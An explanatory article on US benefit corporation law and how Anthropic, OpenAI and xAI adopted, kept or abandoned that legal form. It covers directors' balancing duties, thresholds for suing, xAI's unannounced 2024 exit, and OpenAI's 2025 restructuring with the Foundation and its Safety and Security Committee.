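# Benefit corporation status and the conduct of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

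## What a benefit corporation must do, and who can hold it to that

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with a state government, names a public purpose that the directors must weigh along with profit. Like other for-profit companies, it sells shares, pays taxes and can make its investors rich. People often confuse it with a nonprofit, which has no owners to share in its earnings, or with a "Certified B Corp", a company of any legal kind that has met the social and environmental standards of B Lab, a private organisation. A benefit corporation's status comes from state law, and Maryland passed the first such law in 2010. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual survey from New York University's Grunin Center, lists 42 states that now offer the form, plus the District of Columbia. It includes close to 7,000 confirmed benefit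 corporations, most of them in Colorado and New York, in the 13 jurisdictions with usable public records. Delaware, probably one of the main states for benefit corporations, publishes no list.

Three developers of advanced artificial intelligence have been benefit corporations: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok. They differ sharply in how they test their models, what they publish and how they respond when something goes wrong. Those differences raise the question of how much the legal form restrains a company, and how much its conduct depends on its founders or on a trust or nonprofit with authority over its board. The law requires less of benefit corporations than the name suggests, and very few people can take legal action to enforce those requirements.

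### The duty of an ordinary company's directors

Directors manage other people's money, so the law gives them fiduciary duties to act with care and with loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), by the law firm Akin Gump, described the traditional duty as one to maximize stockholder value. In practice, courts seldom second-guess a board's day-to-day decisions, such as paying for safety research or turning away a lucrative customer, so long as the board can plausibly connect them to the company's long-run interest.

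Directors have less room to consider interests other than the stockholders' when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter as his example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story. On Gadinis's account, Musk's price was so far above what the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing it would have breached their duty to the stockholders, even if the directors had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. If Twitter had been a benefit corporation, its directors could have considered the forum's users too.

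Directors face pressure from the stockholders who elect them as well as from the law. Venture capital investors usually require board seats as a condition of investing in a start-up, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) points out that the stockholders to whom such a board answers are often mainly those same investors. A public purpose in the charter changes what directors may lawfully do, but it does not by itself change who can vote them out.

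### Delaware's version

Delaware's legislature created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in August 2013, in sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this form. The legal publisher Practical Law (2020) describes a PBC as similar to a traditional corporation but with more requirements. This matches section 361, which applies ordinary corporate law to PBCs except where the newer sections add to it or differ from it.

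A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must name in its charter one or more specific public benefits it will promote, and must state in the charter's heading that it is a PBC. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of persons, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, charitable, economic, medical, religious, scientific, technological or of another kind. Almost any aim qualifies, and no official judges whether the aim is worthwhile or whether the company is sincere.

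Section 365 sets the balancing duty. The board must run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which registered the company's shares for sale to the public, lists the same three items on its cover as a notice to investors. Section 365 doesn't rank them or give a formula for trading one against another. Suppose a safety team warns its board that a finished model could help someone build a weapon. The board would meet its duty if it held the model back for three months, losing a billion dollars in sales. It would very probably also meet its duty if it read the warning, added some filters and released the model on schedule.

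Section 365(b) makes it hard for a court to fault either board. A director meets the duty if the decision was "both informed and disinterested" and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This means that the directors looked at the relevant facts before deciding and had no personal stake that could sway them. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself count as such a stake. A chief executive with billions of dollars in shares can therefore vote on whether to delay a profitable product and still count as disinterested, unless the same holding would have created a conflict in an ordinary company.

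Section 365(c) also softens the consequences of failing to balance. Delaware lets a corporation's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the charter says it does. Such directors could therefore lose a lawsuit over the balance and owe no damages if the charter has the usual exemption, though a court could still order the company to do something or to stop doing it.

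Together, these sections permit directors to pursue the public purpose much more than they require it. Directors who give up profit for that purpose are protected from stockholders who would have preferred the money, and directors who choose profit are nearly as well protected. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, pointed out in 2025 that a PBC's directors have, by default, no primary duty to advance the mission above all else. A charter can add that duty, and OpenAI's does so in part, on terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required.

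The duty still requires something of a board, because one that never considered the public benefit would have trouble showing that its decision was informed. A board that knows this has reason to ask for a risk assessment and record the discussion in its minutes. But this constrains only the board's procedure, and a company that meant to behave badly could still keep thorough records.

The reporting requirements are also light. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a benefit report on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must contain the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The company can make this assessment itself. It need not publish the report, use a third-party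 standard or hire an outside certifier, although section 366 allows a company to bind itself to any of these in its charter or bylaws.

### The vote to enter or leave

Delaware once made it hard for a company to become a PBC or to stop being one. When the form was introduced in 2013, an ordinary corporation needed the approval of 90% of each class of its shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed two-thirds to stop being one. In 2015 the legislature cut the vote to become a PBC to two-thirds. Stockholders who objected to a conversion also had appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it in cash. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had the heading "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights".

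The legislature removed all of that in 2020. Section 363 now contains only a rule that stops nonprofit corporations without stock from merging with a PBC. A company therefore becomes a PBC, or stops being one, through the general process for amending any Delaware charter, in which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power approve it.

An argument for the reform was that companies are more willing to become PBCs if they can later give up the status. But the reform also means that a PBC's commitment depends on who controls the board and the majority vote. At Anthropic, a company of the seven co-founders, the Founder LLC, holds a single share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. Under the statute alone, that is enough to approve an amendment, but the board would have to propose it first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees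 with no financial stake, has the power to elect most of the board. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director, and it has promised the two attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the company's mission. The companies or their regulators, rather than Delaware's legislature, added both barriers.

### Nevada's version

Nevada, where xAI incorporated, passed its law in the same year as Delaware, and Nevada's is stricter on several points. Chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Benefit Corporations*, gives every benefit corporation the purpose of creating "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. A company may add specific benefits, but they do not replace the general one.

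Nevada also requires the company to assess that impact against a third-party standard. The organization that writes the standard can have no material financial relationship with the company, and no more than a third of its governing members may represent the industry that it measures. Its criteria, weightings and sources of funding must be public. The company chooses which standard to use, however, and nobody has to audit or certify the result.

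Nevada law requires a benefit corporation to send its shareholders a benefit report every year and post it on its public website. The posted version may omit directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. The report must explain why the company chose its standard, how far it created public benefit, and what hindered it. The board must also give its opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose and, if so, describe the failure. Delaware law requires a report only every two years, and the company can send it to stockholders privately.

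Delaware and Nevada impose fairly similar duties on directors. Nevada's directors must "consider" the effects of their decisions on shareholders, employees, customers, communities, the environment, the company's short- and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public purpose. They need not put any of these ahead of the others unless the company has declared a priority for a specific benefit. The word "consider" is, if anything, weaker than Delaware's "balance". Neither the company nor its directors are liable for damages if the company fails to create public benefit.

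Benefit corporation status is plainly harder to leave in Nevada. A company needs two-thirds of the votes of every class and series of shares, including shares that carry no vote on other matters. The same vote is required to take on the status, change a specific benefit, carry out a merger that would end the status, or sell substantially all the company's property outside the ordinary course of business. This would be a serious obstacle for a company with thousands of scattered shareholders, but a young company with a few friendly investors may only need to collect their signatures. xAI ended its status in May 2024, about a year after taking it on.

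### Who can sue

A stockholder who believes that directors have broken their duty usually brings a derivative suit, a claim on the corporation's behalf in which any money recovered goes to the corporation. Open Casebook's teaching text *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that ordinary Delaware law sets no minimum holding for such a suit, so the owner of one share can try. To enforce the balancing duty, however, section 367 of the Delaware Code currently requires plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day the suit begins. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of that 2% and shares worth at least $2 million. The section was once headed "Derivative suits", but since the 2020 amendments it has covered any kind of action to enforce the duty, including individual ones.

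The difference between the two thresholds is enormous at the size these companies have reached. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83.00 for their first day on the Nasdaq exchange, 19 November 2026. At that price:

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$83.00} \approx 24{,}100 \text{ shares}$$

Anthropic's initial public offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), so a 2% stake was worth about $30 billion. Because its shares are now listed, plaintiffs can sue with $2 million of stock instead, about 15,000 times less. A 2% stake would be about 360 million shares, nearly a third of the 1.127 billion sold in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 a share, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares, which a hundred people could meet together by holding 241 each, worth about $20,000 per person. The number of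 shares needed falls as the price rises, and at $166 a share it would be about 12,050.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so a plaintiff there needs the full 2%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the company became a PBC in October 2025. That implies a company value of about $500 billion, and $10 billion for a 2% holding. An employee with $2 million of OpenAI stock therefore can't sue on that holding, although the same amount of Anthropic's listed stock would be enough. The Grunin Center names two holders with well over 2% of OpenAI, the Foundation and Microsoft, which has 27%. The Foundation has little need to sue, since it appointed the directors and can remove them, and Microsoft is OpenAI's commercial partner.

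A suit is unattractive even for a shareholder who meets the threshold. Section 367 keeps the other conditions for derivative suits, including the rule that the plaintiff must have held stock when the disputed event took place. An activist therefore cannot read about an incident, buy 24,100 shares and bring a derivative suit over it. The plaintiff must also get past the protection for informed and disinterested decisions. Winning would probably bring no damages, and any damages would go to the company, so a holder of $2 million in stock would be paying lawyers with little prospect of personal financial gain.

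An investor who sues may not be defending the principle that supporters of benefit corporations have in mind. The stockholders' financial interests are one of the three things the board must balance, so an investor can sue on the ground that the company has given up too much profit for safety. Everyone with standing owns a good deal of stock, so complaints about lost money will probably be at least as common as complaints about neglect of humanity.

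Nevada allows chapter 78B to be enforced only through a benefit enforcement proceeding. The company can bring one, and so can any of the following on its behalf: a director, a shareholder who held at least 2% of a class or series at the time of the disputed act, an owner of 5% or more of a parent company, or anyone else the articles or bylaws authorise, which could include a users' association or a university. Unlike Delaware, Nevada has no $2 million alternative for listed companies. In other ways its law is more generous to plaintiffs: a single director can sue, failure to post the annual report is a ground for suing, and a judge can make a company that broke the rules without justification pay the plaintiff's costs. When xAI's status became news in December 2023, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* noted that usually only insiders and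 large shareholders can bring a claim.

Users and the public cannot sue under either statute. Under both, directors owe no duty to people merely because the public purpose is meant to benefit them. Someone harmed by a chatbot can still sue under product liability, contract or consumer protection law, as they could if the company were an ordinary one, but the charter's promise to humanity gives them no additional claim.

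Neither law gives state attorneys general a role in enforcing the balance. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled it, and attorneys general oversee nonprofits and their charitable assets. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) allowed OpenAI to change its form only after more than a year of review, and the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so they don't have this leverage over it.

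### When each company held the form

Anthropic became a PBC in 2021. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compared copies of its charter that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. The 2021 version commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replace that phrase with humanity's long-term benefit. Few people outside the company would have noticed the change, which shows that stockholders can rewrite the purpose as well as abandon it.

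The date xAI became a benefit corporation is less certain. The company's state record, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), printed on 14 April 2023, lists only ordinary for-profit articles from 9 March. The Future of Life Institute dates the switch to April 2023, which would put it in the second half of that month. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* connects it to a filing in late November. The institute worked from copies of the charter amendments, so its date is better, and the November document may have been the one that reporters found. xAI's stated purpose was, word for word, the impact that Nevada already expects of every benefit corporation.

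Delaware officials approved the certificate of OpenAI Group PBC at 8:07 a.m. on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a note on an incorporation agent's website. Not For Private Gain later confirmed that the certificate adopts the nonprofit's charitable mission as the public benefit. That mission concerns artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

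| Company | State | Held the form | Purpose in the charter | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | 2021 to the present | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity (different wording in 2021) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority; stockholders elect the rest, and the Founder LLC has 50.1% of that vote |
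| xAI | Nevada | April 2023 (or November 2023) to May 2024 | A material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole | Its stockholders, with no trust or nonprofit above them; Elon Musk led the company |
| OpenAI | Delaware | 28 October 2025 to the present | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove all directors |

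Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have never all been benefit corporations at the same time. Anthropic and xAI were both benefit corporations for about a year at most, under different states' laws. Anthropic and OpenAI have overlapped as public benefit corporations since 28 October 2025, about 17 months after xAI became an ordinary corporation.

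## xAI gives up benefit corporation status, 2024

xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year, and the public did not learn that it had stopped being one until fifteen months later. Sources disagree about how that year began. On the Future of Life Institute's account, xAI started as an ordinary company and amended its charter in April 2023, while Fan and Nguyen describe it as a benefit corporation from its incorporation that March.

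The list of filings on Nevada's SilverFlume portal doesn't settle the question. It labels xAI's first articles "For-Profit", which would probably fit either account, because a Nevada benefit corporation is also a for-profit company and forms under the same general chapter of state law, with an extra statement in its articles. The institute's account is still the better one because it is based on the amendments themselves.

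xAI's charter copied its purpose from Nevada's definition of general public benefit but left out the closing condition, "as assessed against a third-party standard". The omission made no legal difference, because under the Nevada Revised Statutes a benefit corporation's articles cannot limit the chapter that governs it.

The purpose did not mention artificial intelligence. Fan and Nguyen record that xAI's website gave its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe". Nevada law lets a company name the advancement of knowledge as a specific benefit in its articles and rank it above the other interests its directors must consider. xAI could therefore have written its mission into its articles and put it first, but the purpose that the institute quotes is only the general one.

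The status still brought xAI some favourable attention when the press reported it in December 2023. Gizmodo grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups that, on paper, put the public good alongside profit. The Decoder wrote that an outsider would have to assess xAI's impact every year, although Nevada lets a company do this itself.

### Whose votes the exit took

A Nevada company stops being a benefit corporation by deleting from its articles the statement that it is one. As with other amendments, the board proposes the change and the shareholders vote on it. Fan and Nguyen name Musk as xAI's sole director. The company's secretary was Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal money.

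The shareholders' vote was the harder part, at least formally. Nevada requires approval by two-thirds of every class and series of shares, so one small class can block the change even if the founder owns most of the company, unless the founder's allies hold that class.

Who held xAI's shares in early 2024 is not clear. Fan and Nguyen found information on its first rounds of funding scarce. The next round is better documented. On 26 May 2024 xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion by selling Series B preferred stock, at a valuation of $18 billion before the new money. The buyers, who included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity and Saudi Arabia's Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, therefore got about a quarter of the company:

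$$\frac{6}{18+6} = 25\%$$

If the investors already held their shares when xAI amended its charter, they voted as a separate series, and holders of just over a third of that series (a little more than $2 billion of stock) could have blocked the amendment. If the amendment came first, they had no vote on it and bought shares in an ordinary corporation. The Future of Life Institute dates the amendment to May 2024, the month the funding round was announced. The order probably made little difference, since Fan and Nguyen note that many of xAI's funders had connections to Musk's other companies.

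A shareholder who opposed xAI giving up benefit corporation status in 2024 also had less protection than one who had opposed its adoption of that status in 2023. When a Nevada company becomes a benefit corporation, a dissenting shareholder can make it buy their shares at market value. The benefit corporation chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes gives no matching right to a shareholder who objects when the company leaves.

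### Why nobody outside had to know

The chapter doesn't require a company to announce that it is leaving, give a reason or get a regulator's permission. The company must file the amendment with the state, where anyone can look it up, but people may not know to check. Each share certificate of a benefit corporation must state its status, which helps only people who already own shares. As a private company, xAI also didn't have to file the public reports that securities law requires of listed companies.

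The annual benefit report was the one document that should have kept the public informed, and xAI's duty to publish it ended when it gave up the status. A report is due within 120 days of the end of the fiscal year, or together with any other annual report to shareholders. If xAI's fiscal year followed the calendar year, the 120 days for 2023 ended on 29 April 2024, and xAI gave up the status in May. The closeness of these dates could be a coincidence. The $6 billion round is another possible explanation for the change, although Anthropic has raised far more money as a public benefit corporation, so the status doesn't seem to deter investors.

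Giving up the status also had a limited effect on the duties of Musk, the sole director. Nevada requires directors of a benefit corporation to consider people other than shareholders, and it allows directors of an ordinary corporation to do so. Musk could therefore still weigh society's interests, but he no longer had to.

The exit also ended the possibility of a benefit enforcement proceeding. The company and its director could have brought one, but Musk was the director and controlled the company, so in practice it would have been up to large shareholders. The 2% of Series B stock needed to sue was worth $120 million. A large investor could have afforded the lawsuit, but would have been suing a founder whose other companies it might want to invest in.

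### How the change came to light

For a year after the amendment, people who had good reason to know xAI's legal form still got it wrong. In a May report on OpenAI's plans, Fortune (2025) listed xAI with Anthropic among the companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations. A study of AI companies' governance by two law professors, Fan and Nguyen, published in spring 2025, covers xAI's purchase of X that March but still analyses xAI as a benefit corporation.

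xAI gave the same description in court. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company had called itself a "Nevada benefit corporation" since November 2024, when it went to court against OpenAI in a dispute about OpenAI's own drift from its charitable origins. It made the claim again in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being true. Lawyers often copy the description of a party from an earlier document, so this may have been carelessness. Even so, xAI was misdescribing its own charter while it attacked another company over its commitment to a public purpose.

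Outsiders corrected the record. The Future of Life Institute relies on an article published on 25 August 2025 by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses the American courts and public advocacy to reduce risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. The institute also cites a CNBC report from the same day, with a headline about xAI dropping benefit corporation status while fighting OpenAI.

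LASST has since opposed xAI in another case, in which xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* reports that LASST and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief defending the law. As the case's title shows, the business now acts in court through a limited liability company, xAI LLC. Only corporations can elect Nevada's benefit status, so xAI LLC would have to change its legal form to regain it.

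### X, SpaceX and Musk's votes

xAI gave up benefit corporation status before two large deals in which Musk was on both sides. On 28 March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, with its own stock. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting $12 billion of debt. Fan and Nguyen question whether the two companies bargained as strangers would have, and whether the price was fair to both sets of shareholders. They also worry that xAI could train its models on the posts of X's users without their consent. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, Musk, as its only director, would have had to consider the effects on its customers and on society before it bought X.

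SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then bought xAI's parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes this deal and the purchase of X as "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk already controlled the companies involved. SpaceX therefore restated its past accounts to include xAI and X.

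If xAI had still been a Nevada benefit corporation when it was sold, a merger that ended that status would have needed a two-thirds vote, just as giving up the status did in 2024. The 2024 amendment removed that requirement almost two years before the sale. Musk may never have thought of the amendment as preparation for a sale, but it left xAI's investors with one less way to block one.

SpaceX's shares now come in two main classes with different voting power. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Suppose that one person owns all the Class B shares, which make up a fraction *b* of the company, and that everyone else owns Class A. That person's share of the votes is:

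$$\frac{10b}{10b + (1-b)}$$

This passes one half when *b* is greater than 1/11, so about 9% of the company is enough for a majority of the votes. Fund overseers put Musk's stake at 42% of the equity in a letter of protest reported by Fortune (2026). They objected that ordinary shareholders would carry most of the financial risk with little say.

Selling SpaceX shares to the public hardly weakened Musk's voting control. He had 85.1% of the votes before the offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company had estimated that he would keep about 82.3% if the underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, used their whole option to buy extra shares. They did, and SpaceX completed the sale on 15 June 2026. The stock sold was worth about $86 billion at the expected price of $135 a share.

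Musk could control the board with less than that 82.3%. The Class B holders elect a majority of the directors, so he chooses that majority for as long as he has most of the Class B votes. He also chooses the remaining directors while he has most of the votes overall. Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and the fund overseers pointed out that he could lose these jobs only by voting against himself. SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and has chosen to use the exemptions this allows, including one from the requirement that most directors be independent.

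SpaceX describes itself as a Texas corporation on the cover of its prospectus. Texas allows benefit corporations, but the cover has no notice of a public purpose like the one on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. Investors nevertheless know more about who controls xAI than they did when it was a benefit corporation, because securities law requires SpaceX to publish Musk's voting power and report changes to its charter. A change like the one xAI made in May 2024 would now have to appear in a public filing.

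## OpenAI becomes a benefit corporation under a nonprofit, 2025

The board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, and nobody had the legal power to stop it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later testified that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty. According to Lopatto, who covered the testimony for The Verge, Toner had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board took him back within five days. Toner then resigned, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. The directors still had all their legal powers, but if they had refused to reinstate Altman, they would have controlled a company with few employees and no obvious source of money.

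### From capped profits to a 26% stake

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and capped what investors could earn from it, with any profit above the caps going to the nonprofit. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expected success to return "all but a fraction" of the value to the world.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make the for-profit arm a PBC and leave the nonprofit to charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, critics petitioned them to block the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Later that month OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that many of the critics'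 legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". *Obsolete* reports that in the same letter OpenAI said many potential investors had refused to invest because of its nonprofit governance.

The caps still went. Altman's explanation was that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the field, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete's answer is that a cap costs investors nothing unless OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors who wanted the caps gone must have thought that possible. In exchange the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's shares become at least ten times more valuable within 15 years, which takes growth of nearly 17% a year:

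$$10^{1/15} \approx 1.166$$

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025, which lists $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is therefore stock in the company it is supposed to restrain. It gave away about $41 million in 2025.

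### What OpenAI agreed to

The restructuring agreements are a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a statement by Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, that she would not object to the change. Their terms are largely the same. Both attorneys general acted under charity law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

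The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. While the Foundation holds this stock, only its board can appoint directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the business. The memorandum from the California Department of Justice (2025) also requires the Foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells itself or its material assets, or creates almost any new kind of share with a vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

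The Foundation can remove directors too, though other stockholders share this power. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) found that holders of two-thirds of the stock can dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. They can't choose the replacements. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, nearly all the other stockholders have to agree:

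$$\frac{66.7\%}{100\% - 26\%} \approx 90\%$$

With the stakes held in October 2025, Microsoft's 27% and the Foundation's ordinary shares were together enough to stop stockholders from removing a director whom both supported. The threat of removal is weak for now, but that depends on the Foundation keeping its ordinary shares.

The agreements also require OpenAI Group PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. The board therefore cannot consider lost sales when deciding these issues, though Delaware's balancing duty would otherwise allow it. This is probably the most demanding term in the agreements, and OpenAI put it in its charter.

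A director could still have a mission-based reason to release a risky model, such as a sincere belief that humanity would lose from a delay that handed the lead to a less careful competitor. The rule allows that reasoning and forbids only a commercial motive, which is hard to prove when both favor release. It also applies only to safety and security. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not clearly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

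The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can act on these issues. OpenAI created a weaker version of the committee in May 2024, which included Altman and could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, according to Peters of The Verge, OpenAI replaced it with an oversight committee that could delay a launch. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Altman was no longer a member. The restructuring agreements therefore mostly preserved an existing power. They keep the committee inside the nonprofit, require a contract that gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and require the Foundation to notify the attorneys general before any material change to the committee's authority.

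The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit ranges from catastrophic weapons to the everyday harms of widely used chatbots. The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group PBC, but he can observe all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The 15 September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's powers is not public, and neither is the contract, so it is unclear whether the committee's right of approval covers the testing of an unreleased model inside OpenAI, where the 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face began.

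The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a cut to its Class N rights. California must also receive notice before either headquarters leaves the state. The notice doesn't give the attorneys general a veto, but it gives them three weeks in which to ask a court to intervene, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. xAI's move out of benefit corporation status went unnoticed for 15 months, but the Foundation would have to notify two state governments before OpenAI took a similar step.

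Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the attorneys general twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available to meet them every quarter. At least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, had to be serving only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring.

| Subject | What Delaware's PBC statute requires | What OpenAI agreed to |
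|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | No special rule, so stockholders usually elect them | The Foundation alone appoints them |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors balance stockholders' money, the people affected and the public benefit | Directors consider only the mission |
| Halting a release | Nothing | The Foundation's committee can halt one |
| Changing the mission | A board proposal and a majority of the votes | Also the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general |
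| Contact with regulators | Nothing | Meetings with the Foundation twice a year and the company every quarter |
| Separate nonprofit directors | Nothing | At least two |

The six terms and a duty to publish an annual report on the mission all go beyond the statute. Delaware law would let any PBC put most of them in its charter or a contract, but it gives companies no reason to. OpenAI accepted them because it needed two charity regulators not to object. California can enforce its memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

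### Two requests for delay

Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, had sued the company over its turn to profit. The Verge's Lopatto and Field reported that Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026) includes a longer extract, in which Kolter said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted.

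This is evidence that the committee does something, but it is weaker evidence about the restructuring. The committee gained the power to delay models about 13 months before the agreements took effect, and Kolter's account gives neither dates nor reasons, so both requests could have come from that period. The lack of resistance also doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI's executives thought a delay would ruin them. In November 2023 the board seemed to have complete power until people with something to lose opposed it.

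The trial did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case. Musk sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the October 2025 conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI. The jury heard from a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance, and Piedmont Exedra reported that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

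### One set of directors, two sets of duties

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors matters most when the Foundation disagrees with the company, but the two boards have mostly the same members. When the agreements took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of OpenAI Group PBC. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile it on its website.

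A director who sits on both boards owes the Foundation loyalty to the mission, but must balance the mission with stockholders' financial interests on company decisions outside safety and security. The agreements address this with annual training in both sets of duties, given by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the overlap worried him somewhat less because the directors' duty to the mission gives the attorneys general something to enforce. That is a fair point, but enforcement would require an attorney general to prove which of the two loyalties guided a director.

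Some directors also have financial interests outside OpenAI. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. D'Angelo had joined the Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The trial revealed these holdings. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the advocacy coalition EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate the contract. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters. California's memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether a business relationship compromises a director's judgment.

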